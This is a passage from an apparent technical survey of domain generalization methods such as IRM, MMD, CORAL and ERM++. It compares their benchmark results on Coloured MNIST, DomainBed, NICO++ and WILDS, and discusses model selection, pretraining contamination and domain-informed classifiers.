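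The earlier results for CEM fit this explanation. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* reports 17.5% for CEM when the reversed domain is unseen. If CEM scored about the same here, its average of 52.5% would imply about 70% on each of the other two domains. This is an inference, because Nguyen and colleagues do not publish the scores for each domain.

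Only the IRM penalty discourages the network from using colour. MMD and CORAL do not penalise colour when it is the only feature, and the entropy penalty encourages its use.

Model selection also favours colour over shape when the reversed domain is unseen, because colour is more accurate on held-out data from the seen domains. Even if some pair of α and β had produced a network that used shape, Nguyen and colleagues' procedure would have chosen one that used colour instead. In CS-CMNIST, by contrast, shape is the most accurate feature in the seen domains too, so the same procedure selects the right model.

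### A test of each part alone

In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran the kind of comparison that the CS-CMNIST experiment lacks. They started from a loophole in IRM, which is that a network can satisfy its condition by giving each domain its own features.

They built a version of Coloured MNIST that rewards this behaviour. Label 1 applies to 90% of images in one seen domain and 10% in the other, so a network that recognised the domain could classify 90% of the seen images correctly without using the digit. Colour helps to identify the domain because images with label 1 are mostly green in the first seen domain and mostly blue in the second, while images with label 0 are mostly red in both. In the unseen domain, the labels are equally common and most images with label 1 are red.

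The remedy also penalises differences between domains in P(Z|Y), the distribution of features within each class. This discourages features that identify the domain, because they differ between domains even within a class. Matching P(Z) instead would make the error rates in the two seen domains add up to at least 80%, because their class frequencies differ so much.

Guo and colleagues measured the mismatch either with MMD or with a discriminator that also receives the label. They varied how reliably colour follows the pattern in the seen domains and averaged ten runs. These are the accuracies on the unseen domain:

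| Method | Colour 80% reliable | Colour 85% reliable | Colour 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Class-wise MMD alone | 23.0% | 25.2% | 24.2% |
| Class-wise discriminator alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRM alone | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRM with class-wise MMD | 67.1% | 58.5% | 49.0% |
| IRM with class-wise discriminator | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Network trained on greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

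In the first two columns, combining IRM with feature matching within each class works better than either method alone. Matching achieves almost nothing by itself, but adds 8 to 13 points to IRM. When colour is 90% reliable, the benefit disappears and every version of IRM performs about as well as guessing.

Guo and colleagues describe P(Y|shape) as the same in every domain, which is impossible with these class frequencies. If the label matched each shape 75% of the time, at most 75% of the images in any domain could have label 1, but 90% do in the first. P(shape|Y) can stay the same across domains. Shape therefore satisfies class-wise matching but violates the exact IRM condition. This may partly explain why IRM failed, but it is not the whole reason, because IRM still failed when the classes were balanced within each domain.

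Guo and colleagues had not released their code for MMD-IRM, so Nguyen and colleagues used their own implementation, which scored 77.2% on CS-CMNIST.

### When no representation can match both

Different class frequencies limit every method that aims to match both P(Z) and P(Y|Z). Nguyen, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Invariant Representation Learning with Domain Density Transformations*, prove that a representation with both properties exists if and only if P(Y) is the same in all domains. One direction follows from

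P(Y) = Σ_z P(Y|z) P(z)

If both factors on the right are the same in every domain, so is P(Y). Conversely, if P(Y) is the same in every domain, mapping every input to the same constant gives a matching representation. The theorem therefore guarantees that a matching representation exists, but not that it is useful.

The two aims therefore conflict at NIH and Mount Sinai, which have different rates of pneumonia. Resampling the training data would remove the conflict for these two training hospitals, but an unseen hospital could still have a different rate.

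*Weighted Risk Invariance* avoids this conflict by reweighting examples instead of matching P(Z). Suppose a digit classifier errs on 5% of clearly labelled digits and 25% of noisily labelled ones. If clear digits make up 80% of one domain and 20% of another, its error rates are 9% and 21%, and VREx would penalise the difference. If we reweight both domains to contain equal shares of each kind, both error rates become 15% and the penalty disappears. *Weighted Risk Invariance* reports that this method performed well on its noisy version of Coloured MNIST, even with the covariate shift that made IRM and VREx worse.

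### Learning how one domain turns into another

When P(Y) is the same in every domain, Nguyen, Gal and colleagues achieve both kinds of alignment with a single constraint. They assume that an invertible function can turn the inputs of each class in one domain into the inputs of the same class in another. For rotated digits, this function would be a rotation. They prove that if the representation gives an input and its transformed version the same features, P(Z) and P(Y|Z) match across the two domains.

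This is because the transformation maps each class onto itself, so the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains. If the class frequencies are also equal, the joint distribution of features and labels is the same in both domains, as with class-by-class matching.

In practice they learn the transformations from data:

1. A generator network receives an image, its domain and a target domain, and produces a version of the image in the style of the target.
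2. A discriminator tries to distinguish these images from real ones in the target domain, which pushes the generator to make them realistic.
3. A reconstruction penalty requires the generator to recover the original image when it transforms the result back.
4. The classifier then trains on the original images with an added penalty on the squared distance between each image's features and those of its transformed version.

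The theorem requires transformations that preserve the class, but the training in steps 1 to 3 does not use class labels. If the generator turned some 7s into 1s, the penalty would push the features of the two digits together. Nguyen, Gal and colleagues found that the generator almost always preserved the class.

On Rotated MNIST, whose domains are rotations from 0° to 75° in steps of 15°, the method averaged 98.6% accuracy on the unseen angle, compared with 97.2% for the best competing method. Most of the gain came at 0° and 75°, where the unseen angle lies outside the range of training angles. This data set suits the theory unusually well because its domains differ by an exact, invertible transformation and its classes are balanced.

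The method also did well on natural images, where nobody knows whether such transformations exist. It averaged 83.6% on PACS and 76.4% on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections. DGER, an earlier method that also aims to match both distributions, scored 81.4% and 74.4%. The published comparison has no pooled ERM baseline for these data sets and no version of the method without the feature penalty, so it does not isolate the benefit of aligning both distributions.

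### Separate corrections on natural images

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Both Covariate and Conditional Shift for Domain Generalization*, correct each shift differently. For covariate shift, they change the style of the images inside the network. They represent style by the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel, and replace these with random values drawn from a distribution fitted to all the seen domains. This assumes that style carries no information about content.

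For concept shift, they train a separate classifier for each seen domain and combine the answers, instead of using a single classifier for every domain. Each classifier divides a total of 1 between its belief in each class and its uncertainty. Suppose one classifier assigns 0.8 to "dog" and 0.2 to uncertainty, and another assigns 0.3 to "cat" and 0.7 to uncertainty. The combination rule gives about 0.74 to "dog", 0.08 to "cat" and 0.18 to uncertainty, so the more certain classifier has more influence.

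This helps only if at least one of the classifiers is right about the unseen domain and certainty is a good guide to which one. On Coloured MNIST with the reversed domain unseen, the best classifier in each seen domain relies on colour, so a combination of the two would too.

Lin and colleagues report an average accuracy of 88.6% on PACS with ResNet-50, a standard image network, compared with 83.9% for pooled ERM. They took the competing results from other papers and trained their own network with a different recipe, which includes averaging the weights over the course of training. Some of the gain may therefore come from the recipe rather than from correcting either shift.

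They also removed each correction in turn under their own recipe:

| Version | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both corrections | 86.1% | 88.6% |
| Without the style correction | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| Without the combined classifiers | 85.4% | 87.5% |

The full method does best with both networks, so the corrections add to each other. But each adds only about one point with ResNet-50, and a network with only one correction still beats the quoted pooled ERM result by more than 3.5 points. Testing a version with neither correction would have shown how much of that lead comes from the training recipe.

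### The cost of discarding information

Adding more alignment penalties can push a network to discard more information, including information that might be needed in an unseen domain. *Trade-off between reconstruction loss and feature alignment for domain generalization* proposes countering this with a decoder, a second network trained to rebuild the input from the features. Penalising the reconstruction error encourages the first network to keep the details of the input in its features.

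The argument concerns I_u(Y; Z), the mutual information between label and features in the unseen domain. It is at least as large as each of these quantities:

- the same information in the seen domain, minus a loss that grows with the mismatch in P(Y, Z) between the domains
- the information that the input itself carries about the label in the unseen domain, minus a loss that grows with the reconstruction error

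The second limit does not depend on alignment. If the decoder can rebuild every unseen input exactly, the features have lost nothing.

However, information about the label does not guarantee correct answers. In the unseen domain of Coloured MNIST, colour carries 0.53 bits of information about the label and shape only 0.19, because colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time and reversing it would therefore give the right label 90% of the time. A classifier trained only on the seen domains has not learned to reverse it.

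The same paper also proves that the lowest achievable mismatch never rises as the permitted reconstruction error grows. It concludes that no model can minimise both perfectly. The theorem does not establish this, because it also allows the mismatch to be zero throughout, as with two identical domains. But the two goals do conflict when the inputs differ between domains, because features that allow perfect reconstruction must preserve the difference, such as colour in Coloured MNIST.

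Adding a decoder to existing methods produced these accuracies on CS-CMNIST:

| Method | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 61.5% | 71.0% |
| IRM with a bottleneck | 71.8% | 75.6% |
| MMD-IRM | 77.2% | 79.7% |
| CEM | 85.7% | 87.1% |

The decoder helps stronger methods less, probably because weaker methods learn too little about shape and the decoder makes them retain that information. On the original Coloured MNIST, adding the decoder changed the average accuracy of four methods by between −0.3 and +0.5 points. The scores without the decoder came from an earlier benchmark instead of a matched run.

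Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Barycentric-alignment and Reconstruction Loss Minimization for Domain Generalization*, tested the idea on natural images. Their method has no concept penalty. It pulls the features of each seen domain towards a barycentre, the distribution with the lowest average squared transport distance to all of them, and adds a reconstruction penalty. They also ran it without each penalty:

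| Version | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both penalties | 86.5% | 78.8% | 68.8% |
| Without reconstruction | 86.0% | 78.4% | 67.7% |
| Without alignment | 85.3% | 77.9% | 65.7% |

Alignment contributed more than reconstruction on all three data sets. Reconstruction as the only penalty gave no consistent benefit, with results close to the published scores for pooled ERM (85.5%, 77.5% and 66.5%). Adding it to alignment improved results by 0.4 to 1.1 points, as we would expect if reconstruction restores some of what alignment discards.

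## Do these methods beat ordinary training on benchmarks?

Many published gains are hard to interpret because researchers compared results from their own training recipe with results reported in other papers. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares pooled ERM with eight special methods, all trained under the same conditions. None of the eight beat pooled ERM by more than one percentage point on average.

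### A comparison under equal conditions

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, the test suite that Nguyen and colleagues later used. It has seven data sets: Coloured MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita (wild animals, with each camera location as a domain) and DomainNet (objects in six styles). The procedure for each method is:

1. Hold out one domain as the unseen one, and set aside 20% of every domain for choosing between models.
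2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and train a network with each.
3. Choose one of the 20 networks by a fixed rule and measure its accuracy on the unseen domain.
4. Do the same with every other domain held out, and average the results.

They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, which took 45,900 networks. They also compared three rules for step 3:

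- Seen-domain selection takes the network with the highest accuracy on the data set aside from the seen domains.
- Cross-validation leaves out each seen domain in turn, finds the settings that work best on the domain left out, and retrains with them on all the seen domains.
- Unseen-domain selection takes the network with the highest accuracy on data set aside from the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid way to run a benchmark, but it shows what a perfect choice of settings could achieve.

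These are the average accuracies over all seven data sets:

| Selection rule | Pooled ERM | IRM | CORAL | MMD | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| Cross-validation | 63.8% | 62.9% | 63.9% | 64.7% | 61.2% |
| Unseen domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.1% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The one-point limit applies only to these averages, not to individual datasets. When models were selected using data from the seen domains, MMD beat pooled ERM by 2.1 points on Terra Incognita, and IRM scored 5.5 points below pooled ERM on DomainNet.

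Pooled ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home. They credit a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of the usual ResNet-18), strong data augmentation and careful tuning. They point out that the special methods might also improve with these techniques, so the result does not refute the earlier work. However, a gain over a weak baseline is weak evidence that using domain labels helps. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a later version of DomainBed, which covered 14 algorithms, showed that most earlier gains came from inconsistent evaluation.

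### How the choice of model changes the result

On Coloured MNIST, the selection rule matters far more than the training method. The columns give the accuracy when each domain in turn is the unseen one:

| Method and selection rule | Colour matches 90% | Colour matches 80% | Colour matches 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM, seen domains | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% | 52.0% |
| IRM, seen domains | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% | 51.8% |
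| Pooled ERM, cross-validation | 46.0% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 34.2% |
| IRM, cross-validation | 49.3% | 49.5% | 10.0% | 36.3% |
| Pooled ERM, unseen domain | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM, unseen domain | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% | 70.2% |

The average of 52% includes a failure on the reversed domain, where IRM scores 10.1% with seen-domain selection, compared with 65.2% with unseen-domain selection. Both rules were applied to the same 20 trained networks, so IRM had produced networks that relied mainly on shape, but seen-domain selection led to the choice of networks that used colour.

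Cross-validation does badly for a different reason. With only two seen domains, it trains on one and tests on the other. If one of the two is the reversed domain, a network that follows colour scores only 10% or 20% on the domain left out, whereas a network that has learned nothing scores about 50%. Cross-validation therefore favours settings under which the network barely learns. IRM has no advantage here because it cannot detect from a single domain that colour is unstable.

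Training on more domains helps only if a misleading correlation between a feature and the label changes in the added ones. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Coloured MNIST. When colour pointed to the usual label in the new domain, accuracy on the domain where this link is reversed remained far below accuracy on the others. The gap was much smaller when colour in the new domain pointed to the opposite label.

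Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. That choice requires an assumption about the unseen domain, just as training does. Using the seen domains to choose settings assumes that the unseen domain resembles them, but methods such as IRM are designed for cases where it does not.

### Shifts found in practice

Most of the natural images in DomainBed differ in style or source, and few applications require a network trained only on photographs to recognise cartoons. WILDS, a collection of ten data sets, takes its shifts from practical applications. It includes tissue slides from different hospitals, animal photographs from different camera traps, and satellite images from different places and years.

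These methods have no clear advantage over ordinary training on benchmarks. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) cites several studies in which no method consistently outperformed pooled ERM on DomainBed or WILDS.

Camelyon17, the WILDS data set for detecting tumours in tissue slides, is a typical case. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared pooled ERM with 15 other methods on it. Pooled ERM scored 94.7%, and 14 of the others scored between 93.5% and 95.5%.

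### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues suspected that averaging results over mixed data sets hides real strengths of these methods. They distinguish two kinds of shift in the features that do not cause the label. Under diversity shift, some values of a feature, such as the pencil lines of a sketch, occur only in the seen domains or only in the unseen one. Under correlation shift, the same values occur in both, but their relation to the label differs between the seen and unseen domains.

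Let p be the distribution in the seen domains and q the one in the unseen domain. S contains the feature values that occur under only one of them, and T contains those that occur under both. The two measures are

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root reduces the influence of feature values that are rare in either distribution.

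Suppose colour matches the label 10% of the time in one domain and 90% in another. Each colour appears in half the images in each domain, so D_div is 0 and D_cor is ½ × 2 × ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. Ye, Li and colleagues estimate the measures by training a network to tell the two domains apart from the image and its label, then comparing the distributions of that network's features. They estimated D_cor at 0.67 for this pair. When they coloured the images in the second domain almost entirely blue, they estimated D_div at 0.93, close to the maximum of 1.

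*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, but the two correspond only loosely. Correlation shift, measured by D_cor, is also not the same as concept shift in the input. D_cor for colour is equally high in CS-CMNIST and the original Coloured MNIST, although only the original has concept shift in the input.

By these measures, diversity shift dominates in PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17. Correlation shift dominates in Coloured MNIST, in a modified version of CelebA (photographs of faces) and in NICO (animals and vehicles in different contexts). On each data set, a method receives +1 if it scores above the error margin of pooled ERM, −1 if it scores below it and 0 otherwise. These are some of the totals:

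| Method | Four data sets with diversity shift | Three data sets with correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 0 | 0 |
| RSC | +2 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 |
| CORAL | 0 | −1 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | +1 |
| DANN | −2 | −3 |

RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most, and GroupDRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors. No method had a positive total on both groups, so Ye, Li and colleagues argue that every method should be tested on both kinds of shift.

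The totals make the methods look more different than they are. A tiny improvement can count as much as a large one, because the error margin of pooled ERM is sometimes very narrow. MMD scored +2 by gaining 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 points on three data sets and losing 4.3 on the fourth, yet its average accuracy is lower than that of pooled ERM (69.7% against 70.5%).

On the correlation-shift datasets, the +1 scores for VREx and GroupDRO come entirely from Coloured MNIST, where Ye, Li and colleagues selected models using data from the unseen domain. On CelebA, the best methods scored 87.5%, against 87.2% for pooled ERM. IRM had the highest accuracy on Coloured MNIST (60.2%, against 29.9% for pooled ERM), but it did worse than pooled ERM on CelebA and, within the margin of error, no better on NICO. Good results on Coloured MNIST therefore don't reliably predict good results on photographs with spurious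 features.

### What should a fair benchmark contain?

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) is a larger collection, with 232,400 photographs of 80 kinds of object. All 80 kinds share ten domains, such as "on grass" or "in water", and each kind has ten more of its own.

Zhang and colleagues measure covariate shift by how much the disagreement between two classifiers can change from one domain to the other:

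M_cov = max over h₁, h₂ in H of |L_s(h₁, h₂) − L_u(h₁, h₂)|

L_s and L_u are the average losses between the two classifiers' answers in the seen and unseen domains. For concept shift, they take the average loss between the labelling functions f_s and f_u, once over the seen inputs and once over the unseen ones. M_min is the smaller of the two values and M_max is the larger. Two bounds follow for a symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, if H contains both labelling functions:

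R_u(h) ≤ R_s(h) + M_cov + M_min

R_u(h) ≥ M_max − M_cov − R_s(h)

The upper bound extends the one by Zhao and colleagues to more than two classes. The lower bound is the basis of their argument about benchmarks. If M_max exceeds M_cov, even a classifier with no errors in the seen domains must make some in the unseen one, however clever the training method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark needs small concept shift, so that the problem is solvable, and large covariate shift, so that it is difficult. By their estimates, NICO++ is the best on both counts:

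| Data set | M_cov | M_min | M_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434 | 0.537 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247 | 0.612 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303 | 0.523 |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353 | 0.505 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152 | 0.192 |

The high values for concept shift are hard to believe. A sketch of a dog and a photograph of a dog have the same label, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider Coloured MNIST the only DomainBed data set in which the domain affects the true relation between image and label. For PACS, the lower bound on the error in the unseen domain would be about 21% (0.537 − 0.325) minus the error in the seen domains. But Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, reached an error of 3.2% on unseen PACS domains. For the bound to hold, their network would need an error of about 18% in the seen domains, which is very unlikely. They used three seen domains where Zhang and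 colleagues used two, but that hardly explains the discrepancy.

The likely cause is how Zhang and colleagues estimate the labelling functions, using one network trained on the seen domains and another on the unseen ones. If the first network was not trained on sketches and misclassifies one, the error counts as a difference between labelling functions. The estimate therefore mixes concept shift with failure to generalise under covariate shift.

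The special methods do slightly better on NICO++ than on DomainBed. Zhang and colleagues trained on six domains and tested on the other four, in two different splits:

| Method | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| IRM | 68.4% | 70.3% |
| CORAL | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| SWAD | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| EoA | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| Trained on data from the test domains | 85.5% | 86.3% |

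On NICO++, CORAL gains about 1.5 points by aligning the seen domains. SWAD and EoA gain about as much without alignment, by averaging the network's weights from different points in training. All three remain well below a network trained on other images from the test domains. Gains of this size are easier to trust here than on smaller data sets, because the standard deviation of pooled ERM's accuracy between random starts was 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.82 on PACS.

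### A stronger baseline

Weight averaging became part of several leading methods on DomainBed. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) credits SWAD and MIRO with establishing the state of the art there. MIRO keeps the network's features close to those it had before training on the seen domains. Neither method tries to make the seen domains alike.

Teterwak and colleagues went further and improved pooled ERM itself. Nearly all these networks start from weights that someone has already trained on a large image collection, and they can lose useful features while adapting to the seen domains. ERM++ makes several changes to limit this loss and to use the data better:

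- It trains until accuracy on held-out seen data stops improving, then trains again on all the seen data, including the held-out part.
- It starts from better pretrained weights.
- It trains the new final layer alone for a few hundred steps before changing the rest of the network.
- It averages the weights over the course of training.

For ResNet-50, it also lets the network's normalisation layers use statistics from the new data. These are the average accuracies on the five DomainBed data sets other than the two MNIST variants:

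| Method, with ResNet-50 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DANN | 62.6% |
| Pooled ERM | 64.2% |
| CORAL | 64.5% |
| SWAD | 66.9% |
| CORAL with SWAD | 67.3% |
| MIRO with SWAD | 68.1% |
| ERM++ | 68.9% |
| MIRO with ERM++ | 69.4% |

Adding CORAL raises average accuracy by 0.3 points over pooled ERM and by 0.4 over SWAD, whereas the better training procedure in ERM++ raises it by 4.7 over pooled ERM. Weight averaging is the most important part of ERM++, and without it the average falls to 65.9%.

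ERM++ beats every earlier method in the table, but those methods started from older pretrained weights. With the older weights, ERM++ scores 67.6%, slightly below MIRO with SWAD, though it has no new penalty to tune.

The choice of pretrained weights can matter more than any method for using domain labels. Teterwak and colleagues used the same recipe to train a ViT-B, a common transformer network for images, from several sets of pretrained weights. Its accuracy averaged 65.3% with weights from ImageNet (1.4 million labelled photographs), 76.9% with CLIP (400 million images with captions from the web) and 78.6% with DINOv2 (142 million selected images without labels). Weights that give higher accuracy on ImageNet do not always give higher accuracy on these benchmarks. Among four sets of ResNet-50 weights, one with an ImageNet accuracy of 80.4% led to an average of 62.3% on the benchmarks,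 while another with 79.0% led to 68.4%.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) removes this influence by freezing the pretrained network, so that every method works with the same features. IRM and pooled ERM both score 62.2% on PACS and differ by at most 0.4 points on VLCS and Office-Home. The paper reports gains of 2 to 4 points for its own method. However, its PACS baseline is far below the 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained by training the whole network, so the method may not improve on a stronger baseline.

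### Has the model already seen the unseen domain?

A network pretrained on web-scale data has probably seen sketches, paintings and cartoons. If so, the sketches in PACS are not an unseen domain, even when they are held out. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the problem does not mention pretrained weights, although they can leak information about the test domain.

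Teterwak and colleagues looked for such overlap in LAION-400M, a public web collection that stands in for the data behind models like CLIP. They took 200 images from each benchmark, found the most similar image in LAION and checked by eye whether the two were the same. They also measured CLIP's accuracy before any training on the benchmark, when it has only the names of the classes:

| Data set | Images also in LAION | CLIP without training | ERM++ from ImageNet (ResNet-50) | ERM++ from CLIP (ViT-B) |
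|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 96.2% |
| Office-Home | 8% | 82.3% | 74.7% | 85.9% |
| DomainNet | 7.5% | 57.7% | 50.8% | 61.1% |
| VLCS | 0% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 83.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 0% | 23.1% | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0% | 19.7% | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| PCAM (tissue slides) | 0% | 55.3% | 89.4% | 93.7% |

Training CLIP on the seen domains of PACS raises its score by only 0.1 points, so a high PACS score is very weak evidence that a method learns well from those domains. On satellite images, ERM++ does almost no better with CLIP pretraining than with ImageNet pretraining, even though CLIP's pretraining dataset is much larger.

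Duplicates alone do not explain CLIP's success on PACS, because even if CLIP classified all of them correctly, its accuracy on the other 91% of images would still be about 95.7%. CLIP's familiarity with the styles and classes probably matters more. Teterwak and colleagues found that CLIP and DINOv2 weights helped most on benchmarks whose class names had close matches in LAION, with VLCS as an exception. But pretraining can also help on unfamiliar data. DINOv2 weights raised accuracy on satellite images to 54.8%, about seven points above the other two starting points.

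Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues raise the same concern in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025). When ImageNet was the standard training set, researchers could test models on image styles it did not contain. Web-scale collections cover so many styles that this separation no longer holds. According to *Domain-Aware Pruning*, their experiments showed that the apparent success of large pretrained models on such tests is often due to contamination.

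### Do benchmarks test for spurious features?

On most benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the seen domains are also more accurate in the unseen one. When researchers plot the two accuracies for many models, the points lie close to a rising line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If spurious features were a serious problem on a benchmark, a model that exploited them would do better in the seen domains and worse in the unseen one.

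In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks with accuracy on the line fail to test what they should. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they checked still show accuracy on the line. The main condition, stated more simply in Salaudeen's earlier paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, is that the spurious relation must reverse or become sufficiently weak in the unseen domain.

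Coloured MNIST shows why a small change is not enough. If colour matched the label 80% of the time in the unseen domain, it would still predict the label better than shape, which is 75% accurate. Relying on colour becomes a disadvantage only when the match falls below 75%. In the actual unseen domain, colour matches the label 10% of the time, so the model with the higher seen accuracy has the lower unseen accuracy, and the line slopes downwards.

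*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports that in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can also be negatively correlated in natural data. According to the paper, the two should rise together under small shifts and diverge as shifts grow and more features become misleading. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that, for linear classifiers, the positive correlation breaks down when the classifier puts weight on irrelevant features, the shift moves those features against these weights, and the classifier's margins are small.

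A positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across a whole data set can also hide failures in part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* introduces OODSelect, a method that searches the out-of-distribution data for subsets where this correlation does not hold. It found coherent subsets of this kind in widely used benchmarks. A benchmark may therefore contain harmful spurious features that its average accuracy does not reveal.

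Salaudeen and colleagues want benchmarks in which a single feature's relation to the label changes across domains, while Zhang and colleagues want the relation between the whole image and the label to stay the same. A benchmark can meet both requirements, as CS-CMNIST does. For realistic examples, Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change some relations and leave others intact.

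### Why is pooled ERM so hard to beat?

There are four main explanations, and they predict different results:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The benchmarks contain few spurious features that mislead in the unseen domain | Special methods win where such features exist |
| Researchers select the wrong models | Special methods win if selection uses data from the unseen domain |
| Pretraining has already supplied good features | Special methods win without pretraining, or on data unlike the pretraining data |
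| No method can be better on every kind of problem | Each method wins on some data sets and loses on others |

Weak model selection explains the results on Coloured MNIST, but on the other six data sets in DomainBed, even near-ideal selection does not give the special methods a clear lead over pooled ERM. When models are selected using the unseen domain, pooled ERM averages 70.7% across those six. CORAL, the best method, averages 71.0%, and IRM averages about 69%.

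The lack of misleading features explains more because it accounts for both the upward lines and the fact that better general training, as in ERM++, helps more than alignment. There is also evidence that methods can make a large difference where pooled ERM fails. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains over ERM of 38.9 points on Waterbirds, where the background is a spurious feature, and 49.5 points on a version of CelebA. However, its method also had a small amount of unlabelled data from the target domain. Most of the other methods in that comparison generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM.

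Pretraining explains why scores are so high on PACS, but not why the methods score so similarly. Ye, Li and colleagues trained on NICO without pretrained weights because its classes overlap with ImageNet's. Pooled ERM scored 72.1% and the best method scored 74.3%, each with an error margin of nearly two points. IRM scored 73.3%. NICO also has strong correlation shift, so neither pretraining nor a lack of spurious features can fully explain the small gaps between methods there.

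*On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) analyses learning with finite data from each domain and does not require the unseen domain to be a mixture of known ones. It argues that no method can substantially outperform pooled ERM in the worst case over such broad families of problems. A method could still outperform pooled ERM on a narrower family where its assumption is correct.

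A method that discards colour and relies on shape is 65 percentage points more accurate than the colour classifier if colour matches the label 10% of the time in the unseen domain, but 15 points less accurate if it matches 90% of the time. The seen domains, where colour matches 90% and 80% of the time, do not determine which will happen. The mixed totals in OoD-Bench are consistent with this trade-off, although many of the underlying differences are too small to count as clear wins or losses.

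## What if no single classifier suits every domain?

If one annotator labels a sentence positive and another labels it negative, a classifier that receives only the sentence must be wrong for at least one of them, because it can give only one answer. Zhu and colleagues give a real example, the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Two of its five annotators chose "very positive", two chose "somewhat positive" and one chose "very negative", so no single answer can match more than two of the five.

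If each annotator is a domain, alignment cannot remove the error a single classifier makes when annotators disagree. Annotators who read the same sentences have the same P(X), so covariate alignment has nothing to correct. Concept alignment can discard the features they interpret differently, but the classifier still predicts the same label for every annotator. The label depends on the annotator as well as the sentence, so the classifier needs some information about the annotator.

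### Three levels of information

Zhu and colleagues call this information metadata, M. It describes the domain D only partly, and it must be available both in training and when the model is in use. It might be an annotator's age and education, other texts by a product reviewer, or a description of an image's style. They assume that M would add nothing for a classifier that was already given D.

They then compare the best possible classifiers at three levels of information:

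| Input to the classifier | Its answer | Its risk |
|---|---|---|
| x | The most probable label given x, over all domains together | R_pool |
| x and the metadata m | The most probable label given x and m | R_DI |
| x and the domain d | The most probable label given x in that domain | R_full |

DI stands for "domain-informed". Each risk is an average over a random draw of the domain. Extra input can never raise the lowest possible risk, so

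R_pool ≥ R_DI ≥ R_full

IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO cannot have an average risk below R_pool any more than pooled ERM can, because their final classifiers receive only x, even though they use domain labels in training. A lower average risk requires domain information at prediction time.

The matching training method, domain-informed ERM, is pooled ERM with the metadata as an additional input.

To calculate the three risks for an example, suppose that there are only two labels, that annotators form two equally large groups, and that M records the group. The groups favour the same label for 60% of sentences and opposite labels for the other 40%. For every sentence, 90% of each group's members choose the label their group favours. Each annotator always gives a particular sentence the same label.

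- A classifier that receives only the sentence is wrong 10% of the time when the groups agree and 50% of the time when they disagree. R_pool is therefore 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%.
- A classifier that also knows the group is wrong only about the dissenting members, so R_DI is 10%.
- A classifier that knows the individual annotator can always be right, so R_full is 0%.

### How much can metadata help?

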